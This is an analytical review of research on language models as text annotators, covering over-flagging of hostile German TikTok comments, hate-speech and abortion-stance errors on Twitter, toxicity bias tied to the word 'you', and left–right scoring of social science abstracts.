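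Splitting the question may explain only part of the improvement, because the two-question prompt also dropped opposition to policies from the definition, switched from English to German and asked for a short reason for each answer. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, kept the definition the same and changed only whether the models answered one question or several. Across ten model configurations and four hate speech datasets, splitting significantly improved the labels in 20% of comparisons and made them worse in about 37%. GPT-6 Sol's macro-F1 score barely changed on three datasets and fell by 5.7 points (out of 100) on the fourth. The new definition may therefore have helped GPT-5.2 more than the extra question did. Running the one-question format with the German guidelines would settle this.

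There is better evidence that splitting the question helped people. In an earlier pilot, ten other crowdworkers had the same written guidelines but answered a single yes-or-no question, and their agreement was low, with a kappa of only 0.175. Part of the later improvement may come from stricter selection of crowdworkers, since Hakimi and colleagues dropped one person from the main study for disagreeing too often with the others.

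### Welfare, borders and Islam

A clustering program sorted the comments into 22 topics. Some topics had far more human labels than others, and most comments had a label from only one person.

| Topic | Comments with human labels | With several labels | People: hostile | GPT-5.2, one question | GPT-5.2, two questions | Qwen3.5, two questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare and economic competition | 293 | 64 | 33% | 62% | 34% | 49% |
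| Merkel and 2015 | 218 | 65 | 18% | 44% | 39% | 43% |
| Personal hostility | 213 | 46 | 13% | 35% | 16% | 40% |
| Violent crime | 66 | 16 | 44% | 65% | 48% | 68% |
| Border control | 51 | 13 | 33% | 78% | 82% | 88% |
| Islam | 38 | 10 | 66% | 87% | 63% | 92% |

Hakimi and colleagues trace the disagreements to the prompt, the topic and the model. With a one-question prompt, GPT-5.2 labelled 28.7 percentage points more of the welfare comments hostile than people did. With a two-question prompt, the gap fell to 0.7 points, but the model and people still disagreed on a quarter of the comments. The published figures imply that wrongly flagged comments fell from about 100 to 38 while missed ones rose from about 17 to 36, so the gap is small partly because the two kinds of error cancel out.

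Every version labelled more border-control comments hostile than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. GPT-5.2 with two questions labelled 42 of the 51 comments hostile, including all 17 that people had labelled hostile. The guidelines may be partly responsible, because the second question lists demands for stricter borders as a way of portraying immigrants negatively. Someone who read that literally would flag "When are the border controls coming?" The crowdworkers had the same guidelines but seem to have read them less literally. However, an earlier version of the article listed 18 disputed border comments under the one-question prompt, and only six demanded controls. Ten were rhetorical questions to politicians about 2015, when Chancellor Angela Merkel's government let in large numbers of refugees.

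The human labels on border control are also weak. On the 13 comments with several labels, the crowdworkers' alpha was 0.06, hardly better than chance. The models clearly flagged more comments than the crowdworkers did, but with only 51 comments, the size of the gap depends heavily on who labeled each one. The comments about Merkel and 2015 are better evidence that some topics cause over-flagging regardless of the prompt or model. They have four times as many human labels and an alpha of 0.50, and every version still over-flagged them, by 21 to 40 points.

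When both models used the two-question prompt, GPT-5.2 over-flagged comments that insult individuals by 3 points and Qwen3.5 by 27. Qwen3.5 also over-flagged more on welfare and violent crime, but less on refugees and asylum (4 points against GPT-5.2's 13). Turning off Qwen3.5's reasoning usually made its over-flagging slightly worse.

On Islam, as on welfare, the totals were similar but many individual labels differed. With two questions, GPT-5.2 labelled 24 of the 38 comments hostile and people labelled 25, but they disagreed on half of the 38. Compared with the one-question prompt, the two-question prompt reduced the number of wrongly flagged comments only from ten to nine and increased the number of missed ones from two to ten. The model may have missed more because a comment such as "Islam does not belong in Germany" attacks Muslims without mentioning immigration, so a model could answer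 no to the first question. These figures are imprecise because there were so few comments. The earlier version of the article reported that people labelled only 9% of the comments on Islam hostile, but the percentage was apparently calculated from all comments on the topic, including those that no person had labelled.

The models' strictness on welfare was within the human range. One crowdworker labelled 65% of welfare comments hostile, slightly more than GPT-5.2 did with one question. The other five crowdworkers labelled between 18% and 33% hostile.

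An independent expert relabelled 120 comments without seeing the earlier labels and agreed with the crowd majority on 88% of them, but with Qwen3.5 on only 76%. In 26 of the 29 disagreements with Qwen3.5, the model had labelled the comment hostile and the expert had not. The expert noted that some comments took a restrictive position on immigration without insulting anyone, and that in others the model had inferred a reference to immigrants that wasn't in the text. It is therefore hard to attribute the over-flagging to careless labelling by the crowd.

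### Classifiers trained on the labels

Hakimi and colleagues used the labels to train classifiers built on four encoders, a type of small language model. The 3,800 single human labels cost $316. GPT-5.2's two-question labels for the whole immigration collection cost $28, or about a tenth as much once filtering is included. They tested the classifiers on separate comments, each labeled by at least three crowdworkers.

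| Encoder | Score with human labels | Score with GPT-5.2 labels | Errors over 90% confidence, human labels | Errors over 90% confidence, GPT-5.2 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German BERT | 0.740 | 0.718 | 8% | 20% |
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.771 | 14% | 30% |
| GBERT | 0.735 | 0.759 | 9% | 11% |
| XLM-R | 0.725 | 0.752 | 2% | 18% |

The score is macro-F1, which weights the hostile and non-hostile classes equally. GPT-5.2's labels produced better classifiers than human labels on three of the four encoders, even though the same six people supplied both the human training labels and the test labels. Much of the advantage came from having more GPT-5.2 labels. With only 3,800 of them, the scores were within 0.004 of the human-label scores on three encoders and clearly higher only on ModernGBERT.

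The balance of errors was also similar. Classifiers trained on human labels made 1.9 to 2.7 false positives for every false negative, and those trained on GPT-5.2's two-question labels made 1.9 to 2.4. Those trained on Qwen3.5's labels made 2.8 to 3.4.

Classifiers trained on all of GPT-5.2's one-question labels scored between 0.739 and 0.751, beating those trained on human labels on three encoders. Hakimi and colleagues say in their abstract that only the two-question prompt makes machine labels better than human ones, but that holds for 3,800 labels and not for the full collection.

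The classifiers could overcome biased labels partly because Hakimi and colleagues used human labels to set their thresholds. A classifier estimates the probability that a comment is hostile and labels it hostile if that probability is above the threshold. Hakimi and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on a small set of human-labelled comments. For classifiers trained on the one-question labels, the threshold was between 0.55 and 0.65, high enough to drop many of the doubtful hostile labels.

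This adjustment may determine whether training makes the bias larger. GPT-5.2's one-question labels contained about six false positives for every false negative. The earlier version of the article, which mentions no tuned threshold, reported 243 false positives and 21 false negatives for German BERT trained on these labels, a ratio of nearly 12 to 1. In the final version, the ratio was between 2.8 and 3.7 to 1. Training appears to have doubled the imbalance in the earlier version and roughly halved it in the final one. The false positive rate changed much less, from about 27% in the labels to about 30% in the earlier classifier, assuming the test set had the usual share of hostile comments. Most of the jump to 12 to 1 therefore came from the classifier missing fewer hostile comments.

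The over-flagging of border comments carried over into the classifiers. When they were trained on GPT-5.2's two-question labels, border control's share of the false positives was 5.1 times its share of the test comments, compared with 2.4 times for human labels. But the test contained only about 11 border comments, so the difference amounts to roughly four comments. Leaving the topic out changed the overall scores by no more than 0.004, but the effect could matter a great deal to someone studying the border debate.

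### Confident errors and human review

Many systems apply a label automatically when the classifier is confident and send the rest to people. With a 90% cut-off, nobody would review between 2 and 14 of every 100 errors made by a classifier trained on human labels, depending on the encoder. The range rises to between 11 and 30 with GPT-5.2's two-question labels, and to between 21 and 39 with Qwen3.5's. A commenter who criticised immigration policy would then be more likely to lose a post without anyone having read it, and reviewers who saw only the uncertain cases would underestimate how often this happened.

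Part of the difference may come from the amount and consistency of the training data rather than bias in the machine labels. The GPT-5.2 classifiers had nearly seven times as many examples, all labelled by a single model. The human labels came from six people, who each labelled between 17% and 37% of comments hostile, and conflicting examples tend to make a classifier less confident. The one-question and two-question prompts produced similar confidence on errors, so improving the prompt did not solve the problem.

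Hakimi and colleagues' confidence figures cover only the errors, so they can't show which classifier would let human reviewers catch more errors for the same number of reviews. A classifier that is more confident about everything will have a higher share of confident errors. If a platform reviews every comment below a fixed confidence threshold, that classifier lets more errors through but also sends people fewer comments to review. If the platform instead reviews the least confident 20% of comments, only their order matters, so two classifiers that rank the comments identically would send the same ones to people, even if one gave much higher probabilities.

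Platforms can reduce the danger by calibrating the classifier, which means adjusting its probabilities until about 90% of labels given with 90% confidence are correct. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) tested several ways of choosing which machine labels people should check, including labels for the political leaning of news articles and for stance on climate change. One method that set a confidence threshold saved more human checks when it calibrated the scores first. Calibration still requires human labels, and these should cover some comments that the classifier labeled with high confidence, because errors among those are the ones the platform most needs to find.

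### Media-bias classifiers

Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for loaded wording in news sentences in *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*. They drew the sentences from outlets across the political spectrum, with equal numbers of biased and neutral ones from each part of it. Three small open models, now outdated, voted on whether each sentence was biased. The researchers then trained one classifier on about 34,000 of these machine labels and another on about 3,000 expert labels.

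On a test set from the same source as the expert labels, the two classifiers performed about equally well overall but made different errors. As on TikTok, the one trained on machine labels flagged more readily. It found 81% of the biased sentences, compared with 77% for the one trained on expert labels, but 12.5% of the sentences it flagged were not biased, compared with 8.4%.

However, the classifier over-flagged less than the majority vote of the models, which supplied its training labels. That vote was wrong in 14.8% of the sentences it called biased. The improvement depended on having enough data, since a classifier trained on only 3,000 machine labels was wrong in 17.1% of the sentences it flagged. The larger collection probably averaged out some of the models' random mistakes.

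Horych and colleagues also tested the classifiers on matched texts. Replacing one minority with another in a sentence should not change whether its wording is biased, but it changed the machine-trained classifier's label in 14.8% of cases and the expert-trained one's in 10.5%. Changing a place name or replacing a name with a pronoun also affected the machine-trained classifier slightly more. But when the researchers inserted loaded words such as "shockingly" into neutral sentences, the machine-trained classifier recognised the change 66% of the time and the expert-trained one 41%.

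The minority test suggests a greater sensitivity to group names, but it doesn't show prejudice against any particular group because the published result doesn't give the direction of the changes. The result comes from a single training run of each classifier. Horych and colleagues did not run the test on the three models that supplied the labels, so it can't show whether training amplified the sensitivity.

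### Which biases grew

Hakimi and colleagues found that language models labelled a larger share of comments hostile than crowd annotators did, with every prompt and model they tried. Training classifiers on the models' labels did not consistently increase this over-flagging, but the classifiers were more confident in their errors. The two-question prompt removed most of GPT-5.2's excess hostile labels overall and nearly all of them on welfare, but not on border control or on Merkel and 2015.

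The better prompt also did not correct a comparison between the parties' comment sections. The crowdworkers labelled 24.3% of the comments under CDU/CSU videos hostile and 19.2% of those under the Greens' videos, a difference of 5 percentage points. GPT-5.2's labels gave a difference of 17 points with one question and 16 with two. The sample contains only 229 comments on the Greens' videos, but the model and the crowdworkers labelled the same comments, so chance is unlikely to explain such a large discrepancy.

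The models saw only the text of each comment, so the party's name can't have caused this. The more likely cause is that people discuss different topics under different parties' videos, and the models over-flag some topics more than others. The two-question prompt lowered the hostile share by about 12 points in both parties' comment sections, so the difference between them hardly changed. A researcher who used those labels to compare the two audiences would find a gap about three times as large as the one in the crowdworkers' labels, even though the prompt had brought the overall hostile share close to theirs.

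## Offensive language, hate speech and abortion stance on Twitter

Language models labelled too many German TikTok comments hostile, whichever prompt the researchers used. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) gave the same tweets to three open models. One erred in the opposite direction, missing nearly three-quarters of the offensive tweets, while the other two labelled more than half of the non-hateful tweets hateful.

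Kotte tested Zephyr, Mistral-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Instruct, which are now old and have about 7 billion parameters (learned weights) each. The tweets came from TweetEval, a public collection with human labels for hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony. Kotte used between 280 and 860 tweets for each task, tried four prompts and set the temperature to 0.

People tend to give survey answers that make them look good, such as claiming to have voted when they didn't. Kotte suspects that models trained to be agreeable and harmless do something similar when they label text. Training that rewards polite replies might make a model less likely to output "offensive", even for an insult, while training that rewards condemnation of abuse might make it more likely to. On political subjects, the safest-looking label might be the neutral one. This hypothesis is consistent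 with errors in either direction, so finding such errors is only weak evidence for it.

### Missed insults and false alarms

The table gives results for the ordinary prompt, which contained only the task. The labelled shares for offensive language are calculated from Kotte's error rates and macro-F1 scores, which imply that about 28% of those tweets were offensive.

| Task and model | False negative rate | False positive rate | Labelled share | True share |
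|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive, Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% | about 10% | about 28% |
| Offensive, Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% | about 31% | about 28% |
| Offensive, Qwen | 26.3% | 18.1% | about 34% | about 28% |
| Hateful, Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Hateful, Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 75.2% | 43.0% |
| Hateful, Qwen | 6.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% | 43.0% |

Kotte calls Zephyr's pattern leniency and that of Mistral and Qwen overcorrection, but each term fits one task much better than the other. Zephyr was very lenient on offensive language, but on hate speech it produced false positives and false negatives about equally often and had the best macro-F1 of the three. Mistral and Qwen flagged far too many tweets as hateful, but their totals for offensive language were only three to six points too high. A researcher who checked Mistral only on offensive language would therefore not discover how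 much it over-flags hate speech.

All three models understated opposition to abortion, by 24 to 40 percentage points. People had labelled 67.5% of the 280 tweets "against", 16.4% "favor" and 16.1% "none". Zephyr labelled only 27.9% "against", and Mistral and Qwen 43.9% each. Kotte reports that the models overused "none" and calls this neutrality bias.

### Safety wording and other prompts

Kotte's safety prompt described the model as "deeply committed to safety, fairness, and avoiding harm" and as being evaluated for its alignment with human values. The depersonalised prompt described it as a deterministic classification function that should give no opinions. The step-by-step prompt allowed the model to reason briefly before giving a label.

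| Labelled share, by prompt | Hateful, Zephyr | Hateful, Mistral | Hateful, Qwen | Against abortion, Zephyr | Against abortion, Mistral | Against abortion, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.0% | 75.2% | 70.6% | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| Safety | 40.4% | 70.0% | 68.6% | 25.0% | 37.1% | 46.1% |
| Depersonalised | 36.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 28.2% | 38.2% | 47.1% |
| Step by step | 47.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% | 29.6% | 53.9% | 40.7% |
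| True share | 43.0% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 67.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% |

No prompt helped every model on both tasks. Step-by-step reasoning brought Mistral's estimate ten points closer to the true share of opposition to abortion but moved Qwen's further away. Choosing among four defensible prompts shifted Mistral's estimate by up to 16.8 points.

The safety prompt is also a small test of whether Mistral and Qwen over-flagged because their training penalised seeming to tolerate abuse. If so, a reminder about safety and evaluation should have made them flag more tweets, but they flagged slightly fewer. The depersonalised prompt should have weakened any habit tied to the role of a helpful assistant, yet both models still labelled two-thirds of the tweets hateful. Neither result rules out an effect of training, since a learned tendency may not be changed by a sentence in the prompt.

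### A correct total from wrong labels

Under the ordinary prompt, Zephyr's estimate of the share of hate speech was exactly right because its errors cancelled out. Its error rates imply that it missed 68 of the 215 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 68 of the 285 others, so nearly a third of the tweets it called hateful were not.

Adding step-by-step reasoning made Zephyr's labels more accurate but its estimate of the overall share less accurate. The false negative rate fell to 20.2%, or about 43 missed tweets, and the published share implies about 63 false positives. That is roughly 30 fewer errors than before, but the two kinds of error no longer canceled out, so the estimate rose to 47%. Anyone who chose the prompt with the estimate closest to the true share would have picked the one with less accurate labels.

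Errors cancel whenever

prevalence × false negative rate = (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

Suppose 400 of 1,000 posts are hateful. A labeller that misses half of them (200) and wrongly flags a third of the rest (200) still labels 400 posts hateful. That total is correct, but half of the posts it flagged are not hateful.

With fixed error rates, a model's total can be right at only one prevalence. Zephyr's happened to match the test set, where 43% of tweets were hateful, but hate speech is far rarer on Twitter itself. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets sampled from a single day in September 2022, and estimated that 0.29% were hateful. With the same error rates, Zephyr would label about 24% of such tweets hateful. It would probably do somewhat better in practice, because most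 ordinary tweets are clearly not hateful, but its total would still be wrong.

### Comparisons between groups

Even where the total is right, a comparison between groups can be badly wrong. If the error rates are the same in both groups, then

labelled difference = true difference × (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate)

For the labeller that misses half of the hateful posts and wrongly flags a third of the others, the factor is 1 − 1/2 − 1/3, or one-sixth. Suppose two groups write equally many posts, and 70% of one group's posts and 10% of the other's are hateful. The labeller will flag 45% and 35%. The overall rate is still correct at 40%, but the gap has shrunk from 60 points to 10. The factor is 0.45 for Zephyr's hate speech labels and 0.35 for Mistral's, so less than half of any real difference would remain.

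Error rates that are equal across groups only shrink the measured difference between them, as long as the labeller flags a larger share of hateful posts than of harmless ones. Unequal rates can create or reverse a difference. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found a reversal in 1.25 million comments on news sites. Toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of depth in a reply thread according to crowdworkers' labels, but rises by 0.93 points according to Claude Haiku 5.5's.

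The cause was mostly the word "you". Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments without a second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. A single crowdworker, judged against the majority of the others, flagged 6% and 10%. People in long exchanges address one another more often, so the false positives accumulated in the deeper replies. In a matched-text test on a sample of the threads, Yue and Vance replaced "you" with "they" and similar words, which removed two-thirds of the false rise. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". Compared with a single human rater, Haiku clearly amplified the bias, since people showed it in a much weaker form.

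Yue and Vance had Haiku score the comments from 0 to 100 and flagged only as many as the crowd had, but its labels still showed toxicity rising with depth, by 0.23 points per level. Haiku agreed better with the crowd than Google's Gemma model did (a kappa of 0.31, compared with 0.26), so a researcher choosing between them by agreement score would have picked Haiku, even though Gemma correctly showed toxicity falling with depth.

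### Political bias or harder tweets

A model's errors in labeling political stance might depend on its own leaning or on the tweets. Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2025), in *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, tested models from the time of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on two collections of tweets and one of news articles. They compared each model's F1 score for left-leaning stances with its score for right-leaning ones. The gap differed significantly between collections but not between models or prompts. Each model had only 12 results, from three collections and four prompts, so the study doesn't establish that all the models had the same bias.

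The side that the models labelled more accurately also differed between the two tweet collections, even though Ng and colleagues treat both as being about the same election. According to the article's text, the models did better on right-leaning stances in SemEval-2016 and on left-leaning ones in Elections 2016. The column headings of the main results table imply the reverse for both, but in either case the favoured side changed with the collection. A fixed leaning in the models should have favoured the same side in both.

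Part of the gap could come from the F1 score itself, which tends to be higher for a label that is much more common. In SemEval-2016, which also supplied TweetEval's abortion tweets, left-leaning stances are always "for" and right-leaning ones always "against". Suppose a labeller recognises 70% of the tweets in each of Kotte's three abortion categories and divides its mistakes evenly between the other two. Its F1 would be 0.79 for "against" and 0.57 for "favor" because "against" is four times as common. The labeller would seem to favour the right even though it treats both sides the same.

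The tweets can also differ in difficulty. Ng and colleagues print one, on the topic of atheism, that is a prayer to "Papa God" for more patience. A human reader can infer that the writer is not an atheist, but the tweet never mentions atheism. Of the five models shown, three labelled it "for", one "neutral" and one "against". An earlier paper, *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024), found larger imbalances between stance labels on abortion, feminism, Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, and in emotional texts. People often write emotionally about these subjects, so that result fits either explanation.

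Comparing false negative rates instead of F1 scores would remove most of the effect of unequal numbers. Testing mirrored sentences, such as "I could never vote for Clinton" and "I could never vote for Trump", would separate bias from difficulty.

### Tests of newer models

Kotte warns that the error rates may not hold for larger models, but over-flagging also occurs in larger models and outside Twitter. Yue and Vance tested Kotte's Qwen model on their news comments, with a different prompt, and it labelled 57% of them toxic, while the crowd had labelled 7.6%. It must therefore have flagged at least 53% of the non-toxic comments, almost the same as its false positive rate on hate speech in Kotte's test. Two newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, labelled 22% and 27% toxic, respectively, still about three times as many as the crowd did. Despite this over-flagging, they missed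 35% and 25% of the toxic comments, respectively, in a sample of the threads.

Tonneau and colleagues found something similar with GPT-5.1 on their representative tweets. It caught most of the hateful tweets only by flagging many more that weren't hateful.

There is less evidence on models' tendency to label texts neutral. Li, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 3,006 English texts about many subjects in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, and the models labeled 79% and 75% correctly. GPT-5.6's F1 scores were 0.78 for "against", 0.74 for "favor" and 0.82 for "neutral". All three are higher than Zephyr's macro-F1 of 0.47 on abortion, but F1 combines misses and false alarms, so it can't show whether a model overuses a label.

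GPT-5.6 made about 655 errors in 2,584 Chinese conversations, and only 35 of those errors confused support with opposition. Nearly all the others must have confused a stance with "neutral". A test of neutrality bias would need the number of errors in each direction, which Li and colleagues don't report.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on labelled examples from the English collection. It was then right 79.3% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5.6 without examples. A model of this size can evidently label stance quite well once it has been trained on how a particular collection applies its labels. Some of Kotte's errors may therefore come from using the models zero-shot, and not from a lasting tendency to avoid strong labels.

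### Alignment training as an explanation

Kotte measured the errors of three finished models and doesn't claim to have shown that alignment training (post-training meant to make a model helpful and harmless) caused them. The models differ in training data and post-training. Kotte adds that they come from different base families, but two of them, Zephyr and Mistral-Instruct, are closely related. Zephyr's developers tuned Mistral 7B on AI judgements of which replies were better (*Zephyr*, 2023). Mistral-Instruct comes from the same family, though perhaps from a later version of the base model. Since the two err so differently, post-training probably accounts for much of the difference, as it did with the job titles in fact-checking prompts. The cause could be a preference for socially acceptable answers or something else in the training.

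A different definition of the labels could produce the same errors. Kotte's sample instructions use the labels "non-hate or hate speech" without defining either. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) gave nine models definitions of toxicity taken from the wrong dataset. The models under-labelled by 7 to 12 percentage points with narrow definitions, such as those that require an attack on a protected group, and over-labelled by 9 to 13 with broad ones. A model left to supply its own definition could err in either direction, and Zephyr's definition might be narrower than Mistral's. Better instructions may not fully correct this, since definitions, examples and automatic prompt improvement fixed only 34.8% of the errors that the nine models made without them.

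A bias towards neutral labels doesn't require alignment training either. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) compared zero-shot labelling with a keyword list. Both defaulted to "neutral" when a message contained no obvious sign of its stance. A keyword list has no alignment training, so indirect wording must be enough to cause this pattern. Alignment training could still add to it, since *The Neutral Mask* (2026) found that such training makes a model's written answers on politics more balanced.

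Kotte's results on less sensitive tasks also count against a purely social explanation, because they show that the models were sometimes just poor at labelling tweets. Neither "irony" nor "non-irony" is an embarrassing answer, yet Mistral's macro-F1 was 0.62 on irony, the same as on hate speech. Zephyr scored 0.60 on sentiment, lower than on hate speech or offensive language.

A proper test would give the same tweets and written definition to a model before and after alignment training, and compare the probability it assigns to each label. It should include tasks like irony, where no answer is more socially acceptable than another. If training shifted the labels for hate speech and abortion but not those for irony, Kotte's explanation would be much stronger. If it shifted all of them, the cause would more likely be a general change in how the model answers questions.

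## Left–right scores for social science abstracts

Kotte could count each model's mistakes because people had already labelled the tweets. Manzi (2026), in *The ideological orientation of academic social science research 1960–2024*, used language models to place about 600,000 abstracts on a left–right scale, which would have been impractical for human coders. The models placed roughly 90% of the politically relevant abstracts left of centre. Every discipline's average was left of centre in every year, and all the disciplines moved further left between 1990 and 2024.

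Manzi is a doctoral candidate in sociology at Oxford and a senior fellow of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market American think tank. Getting from the scores to the claim that social science leans left takes four assumptions:

1. The models picked out political abstracts equally well on both sides.
2. The scores reflect the position an abstract takes, and not just its topic or tone.
3. A scale built on American politics in 2025 suits papers from 1965 and from other countries.
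4. The models put the political centre in the right place.

Some of Manzi's conclusions need all four assumptions, while others can survive without one or two of them.

### Two labelling steps

Dolan (2026), in *New research finds a persistent and growing leftward tilt*, describes how a model scored 599,194 abstracts from 367 journals in eleven disciplines. The model first judged whether each abstract's claims were relevant to present-day political debates, and it classified 180,311 as relevant. It also rated the ideas from 0 (far right) through 5 (neutral) to 10 (far left), with separate questions about economic and cultural issues. The instructions tied each number to the positions of well-known politicians and think tanks in 2025.

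*Study* (2026), from the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm (NRA-ILA), gives three of these reference points and the averages for six disciplines.

| Reference point or discipline | Score |
|---|---|
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | 8 |
| Gender studies | 7.6 |
| Ethnic studies | 7.4 |
| Elizabeth Warren | 7 |
| Public health | 6.6 |
| Public administration | 6.3 |
| Criminology | 6.2 |
| Joe Biden | 6 |
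| Economics | 5.7 |
| Neutral | 5 |

An abstract therefore counts as left-leaning if it sounds like Joe Biden. The European Conservative's *Oxford Study Reveals 90% Left-Wing Bias in So-Called Social Sciences* reports that most scores were between 6 and 8, and that papers right of centre made up 16% of the total in economics and between 0 and 6% in other fields. The averages lean left mainly because few abstracts scored below 5, not because many were far left.

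Manzi's finding that 90% were left of centre covers only the 30% of abstracts that the model considered politically relevant. About 27% of all the abstracts were both relevant and left of centre. Several reports misstate this main result. The headline of Hot Air's *Study* (2026) and the opening of The College Fix's *Sociologist looked at 180,000 academic papers over 60 years, 90% lean left* both apply the 90% to all social science research.

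The choice of denominator matters just as much for averages. If the relevant abstracts average 6.5 and all the others count as neutral, the overall average is 5.45. *Political expression of academics on Twitter*, which used GPT-based stance labels for 99,274 academics, found averages of 0.043 on cultural issues and 0.018 on economic ones, on a scale from −1 to 1 where positive values are on the left. Averages this close to zero are compatible with a strong leftward lean among the academics who tweet about politics.

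### Which abstracts count as political

If the model is quicker to see politics in left-wing abstracts than in others, it will inflate the left-wing share before it has scored anything. The size of the distortion follows from

observed odds = true odds × (share of left abstracts kept / share of other abstracts kept)

Among the abstracts the model kept, left-wing ones outnumber the others 9 to 1. If the model kept left-wing abstracts at twice the rate of others, the true ratio would be 4.5 to 1, and about 82% of the political abstracts would lean left. The two sides would be equally common only if the model kept left-wing abstracts at nine times the rate of others. The first step could therefore have exaggerated the lean but is very unlikely to have created it.

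A moderate distortion is plausible. An abstract about racial disparities in police stops and one reporting that extra patrols reduce burglary both bear on debates about policing, but the first is recognisably political and the second may look technical. Manzi tested the tool on papers in theoretical mathematics, and it labelled none of them politically relevant. The tool therefore doesn't label everything political, but mathematics is so far from politics that the test can't show how it handles borderline cases.

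Selecting abstracts by their relevance to present-day debates also changes the sample for earlier decades. The military draft divided Americans in the 1960s, but a model judging relevance by the politics of 2025 might discard a paper about it. The early abstracts that remain cover subjects people still argue about, which may not be typical of what was political at the time.

### Topic and position

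Consider three invented abstracts about hiring:

- "Black applicants received fewer callbacks than white applicants with identical CVs."
- "Black and white applicants with identical CVs received equally many callbacks."
- "Governments should enforce anti-discrimination law more strictly."

Only the last example takes a political position. The first two report opposite results from the same experiment, and an honest researcher could have obtained either. If a model scores both as 7, it is labelling the topic. If it gives the first a 7 and the second a 4, it is treating a finding as a political position because one side would welcome it. Both ways of scoring are consistent with an instruction to place an abstract's ideas on a political scale, but they would support different conclusions about the researchers. Testing the model on a few hundred such matched pairs would show how much of a score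 depends on the topic alone.

Manzi acknowledges the problem in an interview with The Chronicle of Higher Education, quoted by The College Fix, saying there is "nothing in this paper that is dispositive evidence of bias". Gender studies might score further left than economics because its researchers are closed-minded, or because its subject offers more discoveries that people consider left-wing. In another part of the interview, quoted by Hot Air, Manzi says the results are consistent with a belief that ideology has corrupted these fields but don't demonstrate that it has. The Hot Air article still concludes that academic research is badly biased, relying on what its author calls outside evidence.

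Topic choice can still be a form of political orientation. Manzi cites earlier research suggesting that professors' politics has at most small effects on teaching, grading and admissions but may influence which subjects they find interesting. Smith, in *Paradigmatic Progressivism*, argues that distortions can enter social science without open activism, and that they all run in the same direction because academics lean the same way. On this view, a discipline with a thousand careful papers on discrimination and almost none on family breakdown has a slant even if every finding is correct. A model that scores by topic would pick up this slant, but a reader might mistake the score for a judgment of the papers' quality.

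Judging a paper's quality requires comparing its conclusions with its evidence. Kelkar (2026), in *What does it mean for social science scholarship to be "ideological"?*, tries this with a much-cited article on schools backed by Silicon Valley money. The article analyses the schools' promotional material but makes a claim about the "lived reality" of education, which promotional material can't establish. Kelkar, who broadly agrees that social science has become politicised, expects the author to reply that the article is about the founders' worldview. Kelkar also says that better research on the same schools reaches the same political position. The abstracts of the careful study and the careless one could therefore easily get the same left–right score.

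Abstracts are also a poor guide to the papers they summarise. Dolan points out that researchers use abstracts to attract editors and may add fashionable political terms, so an abstract can sound more ideological than the paper's methods and data.

### Tone and other shortcuts

Two abstracts on the same topic can differ in tone, and a model may mistake tone for ideology. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* is a useful test because it examines the causal effect of sentiment on perceived ideology. It found that models, especially zero-shot ones, exaggerated this effect on strongly partisan topics. A correlation between sentiment and ideology would not be enough to establish the effect, because the topic alone could produce one. Articles about police shootings, for instance, may be both more negative and more often left-wing than articles about tax credits. The researcher has to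 estimate how the ideology label would change if the sentiment changed while the topic and other relevant features stayed the same.

It is partly legitimate for tone to affect people's labels, since hostility to a policy is often a good sign of where a writer stands. The larger effect of tone on the models' labels is harder to defend, although the human labels are only a baseline, and people could be giving tone too much or too little weight.

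This kind of exaggeration could distort measured trends in scholarship. Suppose a critical tone moves human scores half a point to the left and a model's scores a full point. If the share of critical abstracts rises from 20% to 60% and these effects stay constant, the average human score would move 0.2 points to the left and the average model score 0.4.

Language models can also infer a writer's political alignment from words with no political content, because people's interests and vocabulary vary with their politics. *Political Language in Economics* (Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu, 2024) linked economists' campaign donations and petition signatures to the text of their academic articles, then used an older form of machine learning to predict the political behaviour from the text, including within detailed fields of research. Such associations are useful for estimating an author's politics, but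 a model answering Manzi's question might rely on them and give a paper on a neutral subject a left-leaning score because it sounds like the work of left-leaning people.

### One line for all of politics

Using a single left–right scale assumes that people broadly agree on what left and right mean. Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg found that members of the public gave noisy but largely consistent left–right ratings to political ideas, even ideas they strongly disagreed with, and regardless of details about the speaker's identity. This supports using one scale for political opinions, but a statistical finding about wages is harder to place.

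Other researchers prefer several dimensions, and *A conceptual framework for ideology beyond the left and right (2026)* notes that recent research on political text has moved in this direction. A single score can hide whether a text attacks one side or supports the other. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) used language models to analyse more than 400,000 episodes from six American stations. MSNBC and CNN were partisan mostly because they attacked Republicans, while Fox News reinforced Republican views much more than it attacked Democratic ones. Similarly, one abstract might score 7 for criticising a conservative policy and another for endorsing a progressive theory.

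### A 1965 paper on a 2025 scale

Because Manzi's scale keeps the meaning of "left" fixed, scores from 1965 and 2020 are in the same unit and can show a trend. But the scale measures an abstract's distance from the politics of 2025, not from what people considered the centre when the abstract was written.

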